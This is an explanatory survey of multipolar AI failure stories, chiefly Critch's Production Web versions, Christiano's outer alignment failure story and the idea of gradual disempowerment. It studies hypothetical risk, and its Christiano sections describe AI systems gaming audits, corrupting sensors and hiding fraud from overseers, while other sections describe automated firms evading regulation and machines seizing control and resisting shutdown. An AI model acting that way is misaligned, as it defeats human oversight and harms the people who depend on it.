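# Multipolar failure stories about automated firms and institutions

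## What a multipolar failure story is

A multipolar failure story is an account of a future in which artificial intelligence (AI) ruins or disempowers humanity through interactions among many companies, banks and governments. No single actor is the main cause, and nobody has to intend harm. Researchers and essayists who worry about catastrophic risk from AI have written such stories since the 2010s, largely as an alternative to the familiar plot in which one powerful machine turns against its makers.

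An early example is *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander about a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It starts with the people involved. The inventor of the battery believes that technology improves human life. The workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a very large yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys a car to drive her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone who helps make that profit wants it for the sake of something else.

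The company then fires the inventor and adopts a genetic algorithm, a program that varies designs and keeps the best of them. Robots replace the workers, and a superintelligent program replaces the chief executive. A profit-minded board might approve every one of these changes. Next, a venture capital fund controlled by an algorithm replaces the human shareholders. Finally, the company stops serving the mother and makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials from place to place. Alexander asks readers to imagine the same thing happening everywhere, with automated banks lending to automated companies that supply other automated companies. He calls the result an "ascended economy", which would build mines, railways and factories and have excellent growth figures but no longer serve any human purpose.

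### The basic terms

"Multipolar" describes a situation with many centres of power, none of which controls the rest. A street with six rival bakeries is multipolar, whereas a mining town where the company owns the only shop is unipolar.

In a takeover story, one AI system, or several acting together, deliberately seizes control, as plotters do in a coup. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the reasoning behind most modern versions. Its argument is that people may build agents much more intelligent than themselves, and that agents with the wrong objectives would plausibly have reason to seek power over humans, because power helps with almost any objective. Nothing like this has happened at the battery company so far in the story.

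An AI system has one-to-one alignment if it does what its own user or owner wants. A navigation app that finds each driver the quickest way home has it, in a modest way. But if that route runs down a narrow residential street, thousands of satisfied drivers can make life miserable for the people who live there. Economists call this kind of harm to people outside a transaction an externality. Multipolar failure stories describe the same problem on a larger scale.

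Competitive pressure can force a firm to do something it would otherwise be free to refuse, because refusing would put it out of business. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes an example from early 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Some of this pressure came from the market and some from inside the firm, and one case cannot show how strong such pressure usually is. It does show that capable people can sacrifice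 safety for competitive position even when none of them wants a crash.

Competitors who all face the same pressure can end up in a race to the bottom, in which each gives up something valuable for an edge, the others copy, and everyone loses both the edge and the valuable thing. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, illustrates this with a lake that a thousand fish farms share. In clean water each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so a thousand polluting farms earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month to run, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. Then one farmer turns his filter off. He saves $300, loses $1 to his own waste and earns $999, while his neighbours drop to $699. Once *k* farms have switched off their filters, a farm that still runs one earns 700 − *k* dollars and would earn 999 − *k* by switching it off,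 a gain of $299 whatever *k* is. If each farmer considers only his own earnings, they all switch off their filters and earn nothing.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that the essay appears to assume complete selfishness, and that making people only 95% selfish would go a long way. If the other 5% means that a farmer values a neighbour's dollar at five cents, that would not be enough on this lake. Switching off his filter would cost the other 999 farmers $999 in total, which he would feel as a loss of about $50, but he would gain $299. He would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about thirty cents to leave the filter on. With a $40 filter, though, five cents would be enough, so the objection is strong where restraint requires little sacrifice. Alexander himself also accepts that a government can solve the problem by requiring filters.

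The AI researcher Andrew Critch did most to give these stories their present form. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) defines an agent-agnostic process as one that keeps going whichever actors carry out its steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, the rest keep walking and the straggler catches up. The person at the front may change several times, but the destination stays the same. Critch adds that someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going. He suspects that the same is true of some dangers from AI, and that correcting or shutting down one company would achieve little and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all of them compete.

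Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the level of risk would have stayed much the same if one agent had behaved differently. They compare this with an avalanche, where knowing why the slope grew so steep may help more than knowing what set it off. Their question is a more useful test than asking who is to blame. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah says that "structural" suggests to him a problem for which no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Multipolar failure stories don't require a condition that strong. Someone at Uber did switch off a brake, and one can reasonably hold that person responsible.

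### What the stories are for

A failure story describes a path from the present to a catastrophe in enough detail that other people can challenge the steps. It is a threat model in narrative form. In computer security, a threat model describes how an attack could succeed, including who does what, in what order, and what has to be true at each stage. Defenders use it to find a stage they can block.

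In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says that aligning AI is somewhat harder in his story than he expects, that society copes more competently, and that the outcome is worse. He places the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count, so it is not his forecast. He presents it as the latest in a long run of gradually improving attempts, wants to keep examining the parts that make no sense, and ends with a list of assumptions that a reader could change. One of these is speed. He guesses that the world would take between 3 and 30 years to get from "kind of weird" to runaway technological change. The story sits near the short end of that range, and he thinks a much slower version would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

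The battery company example shows how people can dispute different steps of such a story. Alexander published it with a warning that he did not expect the future to look like this, because he thought a superintelligent system would probably transform the world from inside the laboratory before anyone had built an economy around it. The first reader to comment disputed a different step, arguing that a company can replace its managers and investors, but nobody can replace the customers, because there are seven billion of them. The reader added that even if automation made nearly all of them economically obsolete, a few million extremely rich owners would remain and would still want things.

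This is a good objection to the weakest step in the sequence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts consumer spending at around 70% of US gross domestic product, so much would have to change before the mother and her car dropped out. Alexander anticipated part of the objection. He concedes that the first companies must sell to people and later ones must sell to companies that sell to people, so humans should remain at the bottom of every chain. He still worries that small errors could accumulate. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human customer, and each layer's goals differ slightly from those of the layer below, the hundredth layer may have very different goals. He doesn't estimate how large this effect could become, and says he doesn't know whether it has limits. The disagreement is now specific enough for economists to study with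 their existing tools.

Critics sometimes want a solution along with the problem. Critch refuses to supply one in the same post, arguing that bad things can happen even if nobody knows how to stop them. That seems right for a threat model, whose first purpose is to establish whether there is a threat. Other researchers have begun to drop the narrative altogether. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) redraws a scenario of this kind as a flowchart, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can identify the step they dispute. In the flowchart, growing capability leads to widespread use, which pushes people out of paid work and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive.

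### Where the stories come from

The idea is older than the research field. Philip K. Dick published "Autofac" in the magazine *Galaxy* in November 1955, and SF Encyclopedia singles it out among his several stories about fully automated factories. In the story, a world war brought a network of factories into being. Five years later, the network still decides what the survivors need and delivers it, using up resources as it goes. The survivors want it to stop but can find nobody to tell. On a complaint form, they write that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled", hoping that nonsense will get a response because sensible complaints have not. A machine comes to collect more data, but it cannot follow an argument. Critch notes that "Autofac" strongly resembles the fastest of his own stories.

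*Meditations on Moloch* followed on 30 July 2014. Moloch is the devouring god in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", and Alexander uses the name for outcomes that everybody hates but helps to bring about. He calls the situations that produce them multipolar traps, and lists four things that hold them in check: spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the fact that companies and politicians mostly win by giving customers and voters what they want. In his battery company story, written two years later, the last of these fails. Alexander developed the story from his review of *The Age of Em*, in which the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by computer copies of human minds. He kept Hanson's fast growth and gradual arrival of AI, but removed the human minds. He also credits the philosopher Nick Land as an influence, though he says he may have misread him.

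In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a similar argument to a policy audience. Analysts at the time sorted dangers from AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that this leaves out harm that arises when the technology works as intended and nobody abuses it. Their historical example was the European railway network before the First World War. According to one prominent but still disputed interpretation, its interlocking timetables forced governments to make rapid, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) connected this line of work with Critch's agent-agnostic processes.

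Critch's March 2021 post centers on the Production Web, a story about automated companies that come to need nothing from outside their own network. It reminded Christiano of a draft he had written some months before, and on 7 April he posted his own story, in which automated systems outgrow every means people have of checking on them. In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues widened the subject from companies to culture and the state under the name "gradual disempowerment", and most academic discussion now uses their term. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, describes a new class of scenarios that has recently emerged. That is a fair description of the scholarly literature, but Dick had written fiction about such a scenario seventy years earlier.

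### Two stories that look similar

Suppose that the programs running the battery company, its bank and its suppliers secretly agree to cut people out. Although this involves many systems, it is a takeover story with several conspirators, because people lose control through the agreement. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish their own argument from what they call a "coordinated betrayal" and claim that people could lose their influence without any coordinated power-seeking. An investigator can look for a conspiracy, and engineers can try to build systems that refuse to join one, but neither measure helps if the companies are simply competing.

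The published stories do not always fit this distinction neatly. In Critch's fastest version, three automated organisations agree to divide the Earth among themselves, and Christiano's story ends with machines seizing data centres and stopping or killing the people who try to intervene. A reader could fairly call either ending a takeover. In both cases, however, people lose most of their control through ordinary buying, selling and delegating, well before anyone uses force. Alexander's essay shifts in the same way in its later part, where he imagines superintelligent companies hunting for loopholes in whatever rules people set them.

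The other neighbouring story is misuse by one owner. A billionaire might buy the battery company, the mines and the banks, automate them all, and run them for his own benefit. Most people might fare just as badly as in the ascended economy, but the system would still serve one human's purposes, and stopping him would change the outcome. The few million rich owners in the reader's objection to Alexander belong here too, since a world that caters only to them is an oligarchy. Kulveit and colleagues observe that debate often concerns this concentration of power among a few humans, and ask readers to also consider that much of the power may pass to the AI systems themselves. That claim requires more to be true, because the owners must lose control along with everyone else.

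## How the stories are built

Critch tells the Production Web story four times in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Version 1a contains the whole plot. The other three change who does what, or how fast, but end the same way.

### Version 1a, step by step

AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and several competing technology companies turn it into "management assistant" software. The software analyses a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can also direct their staff, and even settle some conflicts between colleagues, so they hand over most of their own work to it, at this stage by choice.

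The tools then spread through nearly every industry and replace managers at various levels, sometimes including chief executives. Companies that make little use of them begin to fall behind, so a chief executive who distrusts the software has to weigh that distrust against her company's survival.

Automation also changes who trades with whom. Highly automated companies respond faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more inventively, so a small economy develops among mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities. It includes a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. Together, these firms form a closed loop, meaning they can supply everything that any one of them needs and can grow without selling to people. One of them develops a software engineering assistant that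 can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies, who left with very generous retirement packages.

So far almost everyone has gained, and many goods are very cheap. But the authorities are losing track of what the companies do. Human-managed banks are too slow for companies that trade this fast, so the companies switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail that ordinary money would leave. A regulator who suspects something would also struggle to bring a case. Under the consumer welfare standard, antitrust authorities judge a company's conduct mainly by whether it hurts consumers, for example through higher prices, and these companies have lowered prices.

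Loosely speaking, each company is trying to maximise production in its own sector. Its actual objective is encoded in a large network of numerical parameters that nobody can interpret. Developers tuned these parameters for productive business practices early in the boom. The human board members worry that they cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Customers cannot tell either, because both kinds of company sell them the same cheap goods. The two kinds would behave differently only once they no longer needed customers' goodwill.

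In the story, by the time people agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the companies' facilities are everywhere, well defended and essential to daily life, and nobody can stop the companies. Less and less of what they do benefits people. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which humans need but the machines do not, gradually run out.

Critch gives the early steps more support than the late ones. Managers, shareholders, shoppers and even the retiring workers all have a reason to go along with the early steps. He covers the shift from cheap goods to depletion in only a few sentences, where he simply asserts that the companies can keep producing without human customers and that their objectives no longer match what people need.

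### What the other versions change

Critch prints version 1b as an edited copy of 1a, with additions in bold and deletions struck through. In 1b the first product is a coding assistant, and engineers are the ones who find that software can run their projects. Firms also have to negotiate with customers and suppliers, so some use the coding assistant to produce negotiating software. Later a company in the web builds a "manager-assistant", which decides what to build next and instructs the coding software. The coding and management tools arrive in the opposite order from 1a, but the closed loop still forms.

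In version 1c, some banks automate to keep up with the flow of payments, and the companies take their business there. Governments require the companies and their banks to report regularly and in detail on what the companies spend, how the spending relates to their objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and those countries' output and exports boom. Stricter countries follow or lose influence. When some citizens ask for a shutdown, officials can find no way to carry it out short of civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

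Version 1c does the most to explain why regulation fails. The authorities in 1a cannot see enough to act, whereas those in 1c see more and do act. But each country, like the fish farmer with the expensive filter, bears the burden of its own restraint while its neighbours benefit.

Version 1d is faster than the others, taking months instead of years. A fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency and, to get people to use it, gives away software that bargains in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online organisations that run on code and have no owner in charge. The DAOs look for profitable deals, broker them by email and take a cut. Five are running by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90, many of them can predict how human institutions will behave. Some run anonymous news sites, which leak true information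 about companies in ways that make those companies more willing to make deals. By day 150, DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company.

One DAO that has grown rich on the stock market then starts giving away solar-powered houses. It hires about 100,000 carpenters in teams of ten. With help from robots, a team can finish a house in six hours. Each team builds one a day, so the project produces 10,000 houses a day. Robots gradually replace the carpenters and raise output to 100,000 houses a day by the end of the first year. House prices fall, and many homeowners receive free cars, yachts or new houses so they won't press for regulation.

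Early in the second year, three DAOs begin to cover the planet with factories that build factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. If resources never ran out, the number of factories would multiply by six every day. A single factory would become 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, in ten days, which is too little time for most governments to agree on a response.

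Critch's practical reason for including such a fast story is that machines make most of the decisions in it, so a computer scientist could specify more of it in technical terms, then hand some steps back to slower humans and see what changes. But 1d differs from 1a in more than speed, because its DAOs choose the news and hand out gifts to head off opposition, whereas the companies in 1a only have to sell cheap goods. *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios*, which summarizes a comparison of seven prominent scenarios, lists 1d separately as "Flash economy". That seems right, since a reader could reasonably believe 1a and reject 1d.

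### Changing the actors and keeping the ending

Critch tells one story several times with different actors, which makes it hard to blame any of them. Automation starts with managers in one version and with engineers in another, so neither profession can explain the outcome. A reader who wants an explanation has to look at what the versions share, which is the pressure on every firm to produce more, faster and at lower cost.

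Critch uses the same method at a smaller scale in a pair of stories about war. Two hostile countries each build an AI system that monitors the other's weapons. In the first story, each system retaliates automatically if it detects an attack. In the second, human officers monitor the system and are under public orders to retaliate if it reports an attack. In both stories, a system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. The officers make little difference because their orders leave them no discretion. Critch grants that better detectors would make this war less likely and that it could fairly be called an accident, but he argues that the policy of answering threats with threats also helped cause it.

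When Critch's friends are on their way to the restaurant, any of them can fill the role of leader. "The first firm in the industry to automate" and "the country with the loosest rules" are roles in the same sense.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept and comments online as tkgilbert, calls a process agent-agnostic when roles such as producer and consumer explain the major decisions better than facts about particular firms do. An analyst would then ask whether the market has monopolies, where regulation fits in, whether companies are likely to capture their regulators, and whether workers have unions. Gilbert thinks that particular market failures are the most likely path to multipolar failure. He also thinks governments may need new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms, a kind of case that the authorities in version 1a cannot bring.

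Critch suggests that a process that recovers from interruptions, as the walk to the restaurant does, probably has a control loop that keeps it going. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when a room gets cold, whatever the cause. In the Production Web, the control loop is competition. A company that insists on slow human approval loses orders, then either automates or shrinks, and either way overall production speeds up again. Someone who has identified the loop can predict that machines will tend to replace people without knowing which jobs will go first. Critch warns against treating the process as an agent, and he does not think all such processes are harmful. He endorses a proposal by Clark and Hadfield for market-like competition to find regulatory solutions, which he regards as a robust process that would protect people.

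The different versions of the story cannot show that the ending is robust to changes in the details, because Critch chooses the ending each time. In 1b he does not retell the failure of regulation, and notes in brackets that the details are the same as in 1a. The versions only illustrate what a robust ending would mean. Critch makes the fairly modest claim that readers who find the stories easy to imagine probably find the market forces behind them realistic. One reviewer of the post did not find them realistic, and objected that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time. Settling whether the ending is robust would take a model or a body of evidence in which the ending could vary.

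### Two explanations and two remedies

Critch gives two explanations that a surviving historian could offer if one of the first three versions came true. The agent-focused explanation is that many agents destroyed humanity together, with each playing a significant part but none being the main cause. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to increase production created processes that gradually excluded people from controlling the world and eventually from existing.

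He compares these two views to a chemist's and a biologist's descriptions of the same human body. Both can be true, but they suggest different treatments. Someone taking the agent-focused view would try to give every agent a strong preference against pushing people aside. In version 1a, this might mean retraining the management assistant at every firm. Someone taking the agent-agnostic view would reduce the competitive pressure to a tolerable level and find more cooperative ways for firms to deal with one another. In Alexander's lake example, the first remedy would be getting the farmers to care more about their neighbours, and the second would be a law requiring filters.

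Critch considers both kinds of remedy valuable and arguably necessary, but the second is much less developed. He admits that someone still has to work out what a "tolerable level" of pressure would be in any given industry, and what would convince people there that a new arrangement is more cooperative than the old one. He calls this a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules that lead self-interested participants to a good result.

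### The 2023 revision

Critch rewrote the story two years later with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *TASRA* (2023), they place it under "diffusion of responsibility", their category for harm from technology that no single group is mainly accountable for. The new version omits the digital currencies and the antitrust argument. Auditors still learn little, but now only because the companies leave no records that a person can easily read.

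The companies' objectives have also changed, because their software has learned to imitate the decisions of human business leaders and so pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and social status. This is a more ordinary cause of drift, meaning the widening gap between what automated firms pursue and what their owners, customers or citizens want. Human executives already pursue market share and status, but unlike the software, they need air to breathe.

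Critch and Russell use algae to explain how a group of companies could operate without people. An algal bloom lives on sunlight and materials from the sea, and it doesn't need the swimmers its toxins sometimes harm. The comparison makes a closed loop easier to picture, but it doesn't show whether steelworks and power stations could form one.

In the revision, the web changes from helpful to harmful so gradually that the characters have trouble noticing, and even more trouble agreeing on a response. Critch and Russell say that the rest of the story is only one way this could go. It ends with a decision about when and how to physically shut the companies down. Even in the best case, a successful shutdown brings decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. This ending is better motivated than the one in 1a because it gives sensible people a reason to hesitate, even though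 a shutdown will hurt more the longer they depend on the companies.

Critch and Russell then reduce the plot to four steps. The technology spreads while it is still helping its users. Competition moves control from people to AI systems. People cannot agree on when, or how much, to slow down. Once the companies form a closed loop, they have no commercial reason to protect anyone. In the second step, competition rewards companies both for automating their own work and for doing business with partners that have automated theirs. The first pressure alone might produce a highly automated economy that still sells mainly to people. The second leads the companies to trade with one another, and it is the one to look for in real markets.

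### Christiano's story about measurement

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* begins with a boom. Machine learning systems run factories, warehouses and construction sites. Other systems invest in those businesses based on audits that were also produced by machines, and defence contractors use machine learning to design drones. Investors are afraid of missing out, and the US government's first priority is to keep the American boom moving as fast as China's.

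Before long, people can no longer judge the work itself. An engineer looking at a factory design cannot tell what its robots are doing or why one layout is better than another. People therefore judge by results. Shareholders get paid, customers like the products, account balances rise, and the cities survive in war games.

Some embarrassing failures follow. An automated financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it had no revenue. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the communications and make everything look fine from outside.

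People know how to fix each of these frauds. During training, developers give a system a numerical score called a reward, which they can lower if someone later discovers a fraud. They replace the original audits with corrected ones and check on the city by satellite. They audit the auditors, film them in their offices in case someone threatens them, and back up each camera with a hundred others. The systems learn that a good report this quarter earns little reward if it looks suspicious next year. People stop finding frauds, though some may go undetected.

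A system could show this improvement because it has learned to avoid fraud, or because it has learned to avoid only the fraud that people will eventually detect. Both lessons lead to the same behaviour as long as the checks catch everything. A year without alarms is reassuring only if the checks are still good. Suppose they detect a serious problem with probability *d* and never raise a false alarm. A year without alarms then multiplies the odds that a problem exists by 1 − *d*. If *d* is 0.9, the odds fall to a tenth of what they were, but if *d* has dropped to 0.1, they fall by only a tenth. People reading the reports cannot see *d* falling, because a year without alarms looks the same in either case.

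In Christiano's story, the checks become less effective because the world they must cover keeps getting more complicated. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. University departments study machines designed by AI, much as biologists study organisms. Chief executives can still talk as if they understood their businesses, but their AI assistants supply the talking points. Attempts to fix problems also add complexity. When criminals begin to use untraceable drones, governments respond with more cameras and elaborate record-keeping so that somebody is always liable for the damage. These measures keep the streets safe, but AI systems build and maintain them, and people do not understand how they work.

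For a while, watchdogs can explain which developments are dangerous, and their warnings lead to real changes. Later, people train AI systems to look for danger, but these systems can always produce a frightening story, whether or not it is true. Ordinary automated auditors find no problem, while auditors trained to be more sceptical always report one but cannot demonstrate it in terms a person would understand. Taking a factory apart does not help, because nobody can tell what the components are for.

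For much of this time, stopping would still be physically possible, but a country that stopped alone would expect to become militarily irrelevant, and it has AI forecasts to prove it. People are also healthier, better educated and happier by every measure they have, and many live in beautiful new homes. In the end, the machinery for detecting problems breaks down without any report showing it, and people lose control for good. The experts are not especially surprised. They cannot point to one event they should have prevented, because the only real way to improve the sensors was for people to think of new problems in advance, and human thought had become far too slow.

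### How Christiano wants readers to vary it

Critch varies the actors and keeps the ending, while Christiano lists his story's assumptions and says how changing them would change the ending. Besides the three assumptions he marks as unlikely and the question of speed, he discusses how AI systems generalise, meaning what they do in situations their training did not cover. In his story, the systems keep trying to make things look good to people, which is why his title contains the word "outer". Outer alignment concerns whether the goal that training rewards is the one people wanted, and inner alignment concerns whether the finished system pursues the rewarded goal. The story supposes that inner alignment turns out to be a surprisingly small problem.

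One alternative is a system that cares only about the data going into its own training. It would have to seize only the computers it runs on. Another has an unrelated goal and behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. It could leave the sensors alone as long as nobody could take back what it controlled. Christiano expects both to fail earlier than the systems in his story. He thinks they leave more room for a technical solution, but extra sensors would do much less to contain them.

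He also doubts that society would be as competent and united as the story requires. In a messier version, AI systems might commit widespread fraud and theft, and the institutions that should correct them might collapse much sooner. He also leaves out the huge effort that would go into alignment research, much of it with powerful AI assistants. He acknowledges this large omission, but sees a reasonable chance that the problem is just not very tractable.

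One reviewer praised a writer for pointing out the unlikely parts of his own story, because readers can mistake detail for plausibility. A story with a Ponzi scheme, a fake audit and a captured city is easier to believe than a bare claim that oversight will fail, but it is less likely to come true exactly as told because every added event also has to happen.

Clarke and Martin (2021) wrote *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* after finding it hard to see how such scenarios differed. They define "takeover" more broadly than this subject usually requires, as any future in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions. Both stories fit that definition, but they reach that outcome in different ways.

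| | Production Web, version 1a | Christiano's story |
|---|---|---|
| Starting technology | Software that advises managers and then directs their staff | Machine learning in factories, finance, construction and defence |
| What keeps the process going | Firms that automate less lose business | Rivalry between firms and states, and repairs that keep results looking good |
| Role of regulators | They lose the paper trail and have no antitrust case | They stop the early frauds, then depend on automated oversight |
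| Point of no return | People need the companies' facilities and cannot stop them | People cannot tell true warnings from false ones |
| Steps left unexplained | Why production continues without human customers, and why it turns against human survival | Why so much alignment research fails, and how so many systems corrupt the sensors without anyone noticing |

The most important difference between the stories is the role of regulators. Critch's regulators fall behind early, so a reader who has more faith in government can reject the story at that point. Christiano's regulators do well for a long time, and the danger comes from their success. But his story requires more capable AI systems, because they have to defeat a very large number of independent checks.

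### A retelling from 2025

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), part of a textbook on AI safety, retells the Production Web. It starts with machines already in use, such as John Deere's self-driving tractors and Amazon's warehouse robots. In this version, a company automates purchasing, then scheduling, then deliveries and customer service, without planning to automate completely. For physical jobs that robots cannot yet do, its software hires people through gig-work apps and sends instructions to their phones, for example to carry 47 boxes from one part of a warehouse to another.

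They also supply a mechanism that the 2021 versions only sketch. An automated steel manufacturer needs iron ore, and its purchasing system requests prices from hundreds of suppliers. Most take hours or days to reply, because a salesperson has to check the stock and consult a manager, but a few have automated systems that reply within seconds. Delays cost money, so within months the steel company buys only from the automated suppliers, even though nobody told it to avoid human beings. The example is useful because researchers could check it against purchasing records, although a real buyer might well wait a day for a lower price.

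Secrecy plays a smaller part in this story than it did in 2021. The law requires AI systems to write out their reasoning, and people can read it, but they cannot keep up. The purchasing system places hundreds of orders while managers are reviewing the first batch. When a chief executive insists on human approval, her company takes hours to close deals while competitors take minutes, and her shareholders revolt.

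Grey and Segerie also extend the race between countries. When several governments require human oversight of major business decisions, the software in charge of the companies announces plans to relocate them or turns them into DAOs with no home country. Other governments offer tax breaks, because these companies bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals for a workforce. A treaty fails because any country that cheats can capture the markets of those that comply. Meanwhile, high taxes and redistribution keep most people comfortable, and automated systems come to run the electricity grid, the water supply and food distribution. The story can then end in a sudden catastrophe, which Grey and Segerie call a "bang", or in a slow accumulation of harm, a "whimper". Their story follows one path to different endings, whereas Critch varied the path and kept the ending the same.

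### A version in which people stay in charge

A story can also start with the same automated factories and end much more happily. Suppose AI systems take over nearly all mental and physical work but remain tools with no desires of their own. A successful company might then need only one to three people, to decide what it should try to do. Everything the factories make is for somebody, because only people want things. Governments tax or invest in the companies and pay every citizen an income, partly so that people can keep buying things and partly to prevent a revolt. People who live on this income have excellent food, medical care and entertainment, but may still feel poor in a society that has trillionaires.

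This story changes one assumption in the Production Web, about where demand comes from. In Critch's versions, companies can keep expanding by selling to one another. In this story, that expansion would be a bubble and would collapse once investors noticed that no person wanted the final product.

That protects people as a group better than it protects most individuals. If governments paid no income to the poor, the factories could stay busy making palaces and rockets for the rich, so the economy does not strictly need many ordinary customers. The payments would then depend on the majority's power to respond if the payments stopped, either by voting or by attacking the automated infrastructure. Automated police and armies could make such attacks much less effective.

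## What makes a story checkable

The Production Web and the happier story about automated factories begin the same way, but they differ on whether companies can keep growing when no person wants the final product. To settle this, readers have to separate the claim from the rest of the plot and ask what an economist would observe if it were true or if it were false, rather than which story feels more realistic.

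In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat every step between a first failure and a permanent catastrophe as a claim that needs its own argument. They warn that evidence for one step does not automatically support the others. For example, a survey showing that most large firms use AI agents is good evidence that firms adopt them, but not that anyone will run out of drinking water.

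### The seven links

This reference breaks the stories into seven links. The breakdown does not come from Critch or Christiano. Firms automate because those that hold back lose business (adoption). Owners let software make decisions as well as carry them out, and they cut back on check-ins, when an automated manager pauses for people to review and correct it (delegation). The automated firms form a closed loop (closure). Their goals move away from what people want (drift). Inspectors can no longer find the problems (loss of oversight). People who do see a problem cannot halt it (failure to stop). Finally, people lose things they need, or permanently lose their say over the future (harm).

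| Link | What to measure | A finding in favour | A finding against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Market share and survival of firms that automate, compared with similar firms that don't | Slow adopters shrink or close | Slow adopters keep their customers for years |
| Delegation | Share of large decisions that a person reviews with time to refuse | The share falls fastest where competition is fiercest | Firms keep their reviews after rivals drop them |
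| Closure | Share of automated firms' sales that go to other automated firms | The share rises, and the group grows while its sales to households fall | The group stops growing when household demand falls |
| Drift | How often owners with time and full information would reverse an automated decision | Reversals become more common as chains of automated firms lengthen | The rate stays level or falls |
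| Loss of oversight | Share of deliberately planted faults that inspectors find | The share falls as systems become more complex | Inspectors keep up, perhaps with automated help |
| Failure to stop | Time and cost of shutting a system down once people agree that it does harm | Both keep growing, and agreed shutdowns never happen | Firms and governments complete shutdowns at a bearable cost |
| Harm | Access to food, water, clean air and housing, and people's power to change decisions | Either declines while output rises | Both hold up as automation spreads, or recover after a fall |

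A high share of sales between automated firms is not enough to show closure. A steelworks already sells almost nothing to households, yet much of its steel ends up in cars and kitchens. Suppose automated firms sell 90% of their output to one another and 10% to people. If they use up everything they buy as parts, a product reaches a person at the tenth sale on average, so the economy still works for people. If they instead keep the goods to build more factories, the goods may never reach anyone. The supporting finding in the table therefore also requires sales to households to fall.

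Planting faults would help with the years without alarms in Christiano's story. If a regulator hides twenty false entries in a set of accounts and the auditors find eighteen, the regulator has a direct estimate of how good the auditors are. Airports test their screeners similarly, by sending people through with fake weapons. But someone has to invent faults as subtle as the real ones, and in Christiano's story people eventually become unable to do that.

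The last row has two measures because the stories end in different ways. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, which people could suffer while remaining alive and materially comfortable. For them, disempowerment requires a permanent loss of control. Delegation alone does not qualify, because people may keep the right to take decisions back and the institutions they need to do so.

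Most of what researchers can measure now concerns the first two of the seven links. By the time anyone could measure the last two directly, it might be too late to use the results. The best available evidence on those two comes from drills and from how societies have handled earlier harms.

### Why approval is a poor test

In both Critch's and Christiano's stories, life keeps improving for most people until late in the plot. Until then, a simpler check, asking people whether they like how things are going and seeing whether they can buy more than they could last year, would find no problem. Rising consumption barely helps distinguish these stories from harmless automation, which would also make people richer.

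The check works less well when what people want drifts. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that people notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop counting, but may not notice losing control over their culture, because culture shapes the wants by which they judge it. The paper defines memetic capture as a process in which AI systems displace the ways communities make, select, pass on and argue about culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they cannot recognise the change. This could happen as AI produces more of the stories and music, chooses more of what people see, and replaces friends, therapists and debating partners.

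A woman who would be appalled today at the idea of having a chatbot as her closest friend might say she is content after five years with one. She may have been wrong before and found something good, or the five years may have changed her standards. We could not tell which from her answer to a survey.

If we count unhappy people as evidence that AI does harm, and happy people as evidence that it has captured them, then no observation could count against the theory. People also change their values for good reasons. Many people once disapproved of married women having jobs, and it would be perverse to treat their grandchildren's approval as evidence of capture.

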